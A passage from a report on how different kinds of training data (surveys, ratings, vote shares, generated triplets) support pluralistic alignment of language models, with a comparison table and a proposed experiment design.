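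The organisers of the invented project could test this. They could ask 200 participants a few survey questions, generate five triplets from each person's answers, and have the same people choose between the two replies in each triplet without seeing the labels. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's choices, the 1,000 judgments would measure how often people chose the "preferred" reply to within about 4 percentage points. If the rate were only 60 per cent, the generated data would mostly reflect the models' guesses. At 90 per cent, the organisers could generate data for rare situations and save participants for questions the survey doesn't cover.

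Survey answers can also conflict with a developer's safety rules. PLURAL contains replies that defend bribery, written for respondents who said it was justifiable. Training hardly moved the models towards countries' scores on gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training had made them less likely to favour unequal rights. Agarwal and colleagues leave developers to decide which values a model should express.

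### Matching data to the kind of pluralism

These experiments measured different things, so a developer can't rank the types of data by comparing the percentages. The table shows which kind of pluralism each result relates to.

| Training data | Covering many views (Overton) | Following a perspective (steerable) | Matching shares (distributional) | Direct comparison with other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
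| Ratings from separate groups | No test | Small differences between groups' models | No test | None |
| Vote shares for pairs of answers | Proposed, but no test | Proposed, but no test | Better than always picking the majority | None |
| Group answers to surveys | No test | Helps on multiple-choice questions | Much closer to real answers | With text from communities |
| Triplets generated from surveys | No test | Closer to country averages, with countries too alike | Checked in the data, not in trained models | With Community Alignment and invented personas |
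| Jointly generated answers | Wider range of candidates, but no test of the trained model's coverage | Large gains, according to a model judge | No test | With independent samples and answers from 21 models |

Value profiles and past ratings would also belong in the steerable column, but their test measured how well a decoder predicted people's ratings, not what a chatbot wrote.

The Overton column has the fewest entries, and none of these experiments trained on lists of positions that people defend. The closest substitutes are the written reasons and proposed alternatives that some participants supply.

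None of these experiments trained copies of one model on different types of data that cost the same to collect, then tested them for all three kinds of pluralism. The invented project's organisers could do this on a small scale. They could collect choices with reasons, ratings, and survey answers, using the same number of participant hours for each, and train a copy of one model on each type. They would then test every copy on the same unseen prompts, measuring how many of the participants' positions each copy mentions, how closely it follows an instruction to answer for one country, and how well its answers match the split of opinion there.
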